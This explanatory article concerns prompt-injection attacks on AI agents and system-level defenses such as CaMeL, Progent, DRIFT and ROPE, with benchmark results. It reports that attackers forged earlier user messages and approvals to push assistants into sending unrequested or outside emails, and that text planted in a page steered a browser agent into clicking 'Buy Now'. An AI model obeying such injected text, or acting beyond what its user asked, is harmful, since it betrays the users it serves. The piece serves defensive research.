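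A developer can write a defensive prompt to avoid either error, but not both. The better choice depends on how often each situation occurs and how much each error costs. Suppose paying a forged claim costs $2,000 and refusing a genuine one costs $20 in staff time. If one claim in 1,000 is forged, paying them all costs an average of $2 per claim, and refusing them all costs about $20. Refusing becomes cheaper once more than about 1% of claims are forged. Attackers who learn that the agent pays will send more forgeries, so a rule that was right when the developer wrote it can become wrong without any change to the model or prompt.

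Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how well current models handle such claims. An assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had permission to send email whenever that was appropriate, but in 150 scenarios the user had asked only for something like a summary. A second copy of the model had up to 45 attempts per scenario to write an email that would make the assistant send a reply anyway. These emails succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The assistant's prompt told it to use its own judgment and not to ask the user, which probably made these attacks easier.

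Another of their tests measured the effect of an explicit rule in 100 scenarios. In each, a colleague's email contained one request that the assistant was allowed to carry out and another that required writing to someone outside the company. Without a rule about outside contacts, the assistant wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 34% on GPT-5.4 and 65% on GPT-5.2. When the user added that such messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. But nobody was attacking the assistant in this test. An attacker who knew the rule could forge the approval, which is the same problem as with the two identical emails.

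### The cost of an attack that exists

Even when an attack is proven to exist, it may be too expensive for anyone to find. A thief could guess a bank card's PIN, but with 10,000 possibilities and three tries, few bother. If each attempt on an email assistant costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected cost of the first success is *c*/*p*. At a tenth of a cent per email and a success rate of one in a million, that is $1,000. An attacker who expects to gain less than that has no reason to try, so a defense with known flaws could remain effective for years.

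The four arguments neither rule this out for a real defensive prompt nor support it. Cryptographers can argue that breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has, because it would mean solving a problem they have studied for decades. Nobody has a comparable argument for a prompt written in English. The only evidence that *p* is small is that attackers have failed so far, and *p* can rise as soon as one of them has a better idea or the developer changes the model.

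### The comparison with SQL injection

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, reached a similar conclusion because language models have no counterpart to parameterized queries. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data in the prompt, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

David C proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". No product can remove all of the risk, so an organization has to reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it could do. If it can't tolerate the risk that is left, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

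In this advice, prompt-level defenses come second to ordinary program code that limits what the system can do. David C recommends marking outside text as data because it makes attacks harder, and warns against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can always rephrase. Monitoring also helps, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed tool calls can reveal them.

The history of SQL injection is a reason not to delay defenses. Security researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made such attacks rare only after a decade of data leaks. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their software.

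### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Parameterized queries work because the command is complete before the data arrives. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the same principle to agents. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in Lily's latest email:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds Lily's latest email, takes the address from it, opens the notes and sends them to that address.
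2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When a line needs a fact from the email, a second model reads the text and returns a value, such as the address. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees the email.
4. The software keeps a record of where each value came from.
5. Before any call that sends data or changes something, the software checks these records against fixed rules and can block the call.

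Suppose Lily's email contains an injection that asks for the user's whole mailbox. The injection may deceive the second model, but that model can't call a tool. The mailbox stays private because no line of the program forwards it, and the injection can't add one, however persuasive it is.

An injection can still change the values that the plan uses. It might make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Lily's, and the notes would then go to the attacker unless the rules in the last step prevented it. If the user had asked for a summary, the injection could make the summary false. Rules that are too loose can also let attacks through.

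A fixed plan also can't handle a request such as "do what John's email asks", because the planning model would have to read the email to know which steps to include. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against an attacker that revised its injections based only on how often they worked. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defense did.

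### Rules for single actions and values

Later designs try to recover some of this lost usefulness. Progent turns the user's request into a list of allowed and forbidden tool calls. DRIFT predicts the steps the task should take and has a language model judge any departure from them. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the order of steps open and controls where sensitive values come from.

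Before the task begins, a model that reads only trusted material chooses a rule for each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule might require the value to appear in the user's request, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's own records. Ordinary software then labels everything the agent reads, using facts the attacker can't forge, such as a sender's verified address. When the agent tries to send or change something, the software checks that each value appears in full in a permitted source.

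In one test, the user asked for a summary of a document Lily had shared and wanted it sent to her. DRIFT had predicted Lily's address from the request alone and rejected the real one because it didn't match. ROPE accepted the real address because it appeared in a message from Lily, whom the user had named.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could have written can never pass one of these source checks, and that rewording an injection can't change the decision about a given value. The proofs assume that the labels are accurate, the user's records stay uncorrupted and the list of sensitive tools is complete. Even when these assumptions hold, the check can refuse a correct result. If an agent correctly adds up two invoices, for example, the check can refuse the total because it appears in neither of them.

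The team compared the defenses on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan midway. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, an older model. Each attack success rate is the share of pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal in which the attack succeeded. The last column shows results against the AutoDojo attacker.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, of 60 | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
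|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 49.6% | – |
| ROPE | 22 | 0.3% | Almost unchanged |
| DRIFT | 11 | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| Progent | 4 | – | Over 12% |
| CaMeL | 0 | – | – |

With Qwen3-235B as the agent, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. A language model makes some of DRIFT's decisions while the task is running, so persuasive text can still influence them. ROPE's lead calls for some caution because its developers ran the comparison and used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to choose ROPE's rules.

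### Replaying AutoPI's attacks

Damianakis and Psounis independently tested three defenses. They took injections that AutoPI, their automated attacker, had used successfully against an undefended Qwen3.6-35B, and replayed one per scenario with each defense in place. They left out CaMeL because it resists injected text by design, so rewriting the text can't test it. On the 351 scenarios that all three defenses supported, 7.7% of the injections succeeded again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE.

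These rates are lower bounds on what AutoPI could achieve, because it wrote the injections for a model with no defense and each got a single try. An attacker that could see the defended agent's responses and revise the text would presumably do better, as the AutoDojo attacker did against DRIFT. The rates also cover only the 351 scenarios that AutoPI had already broken. Over all 389 scenarios in the same three suites, the lower bounds would be 6.9%, 2.3% and 7.5%.

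The defenses reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. In the AutoDojo tests, which used the same suites but different models, Ma and colleagues found that Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points. The performance loss from a system-level defense evidently depends a great deal on the agent, so a developer has to measure it on the actual product.

### Permissions and data

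Rewording an injection is the attacker's easiest method, and the strictest of these designs take it away for the actions they control. Rewording can't add a step to CaMeL's plan or get a forbidden value past ROPE. Attackers then have to work within what the rules permit. After ShadowLeak, for example, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from building web addresses, so attackers supplied complete ones.

Attackers can also supply false facts instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Claude Code. In one example, the user asks the browser agent to summarize the customer reviews on a shopping page. Text planted in the page imitates the description of a "Read More" button but uses the identifier of the "Buy Now" button, so the agent clicks "Buy Now" when it tries to see the rest of a review. A fixed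 plan for reading the page might have excluded the click, but a browser agent often has to choose what to click based on the page's content.

People use assistants to avoid spelling out every detail, which makes attacks easier. In the AutoDojo tests with no defense, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and in at most 63.9% when the request named the action. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. Progent and DRIFT achieved this partly because they limited the agent to reading when the request named no action, which also stops it from doing what the user wanted.

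A list of permissions is easier to defend than a prompt in that engineers can read, test and correct it like other software. But the list grows with every tool the agent gains, and a trusted source can turn hostile. For example, someone who takes over Lily's mailbox can do whatever ROPE allows Lily to do.

Some values have to stay unrestricted, such as the wording of a reply or the order of items in a summary, and ROPE's proofs don't cover them. If a message from a seed catalogue includes an instruction to put it first in the morning's list of messages, the assistant can comply without making a forbidden call. Protection against this still has to come from the model's training, its prompt and any filters around it.
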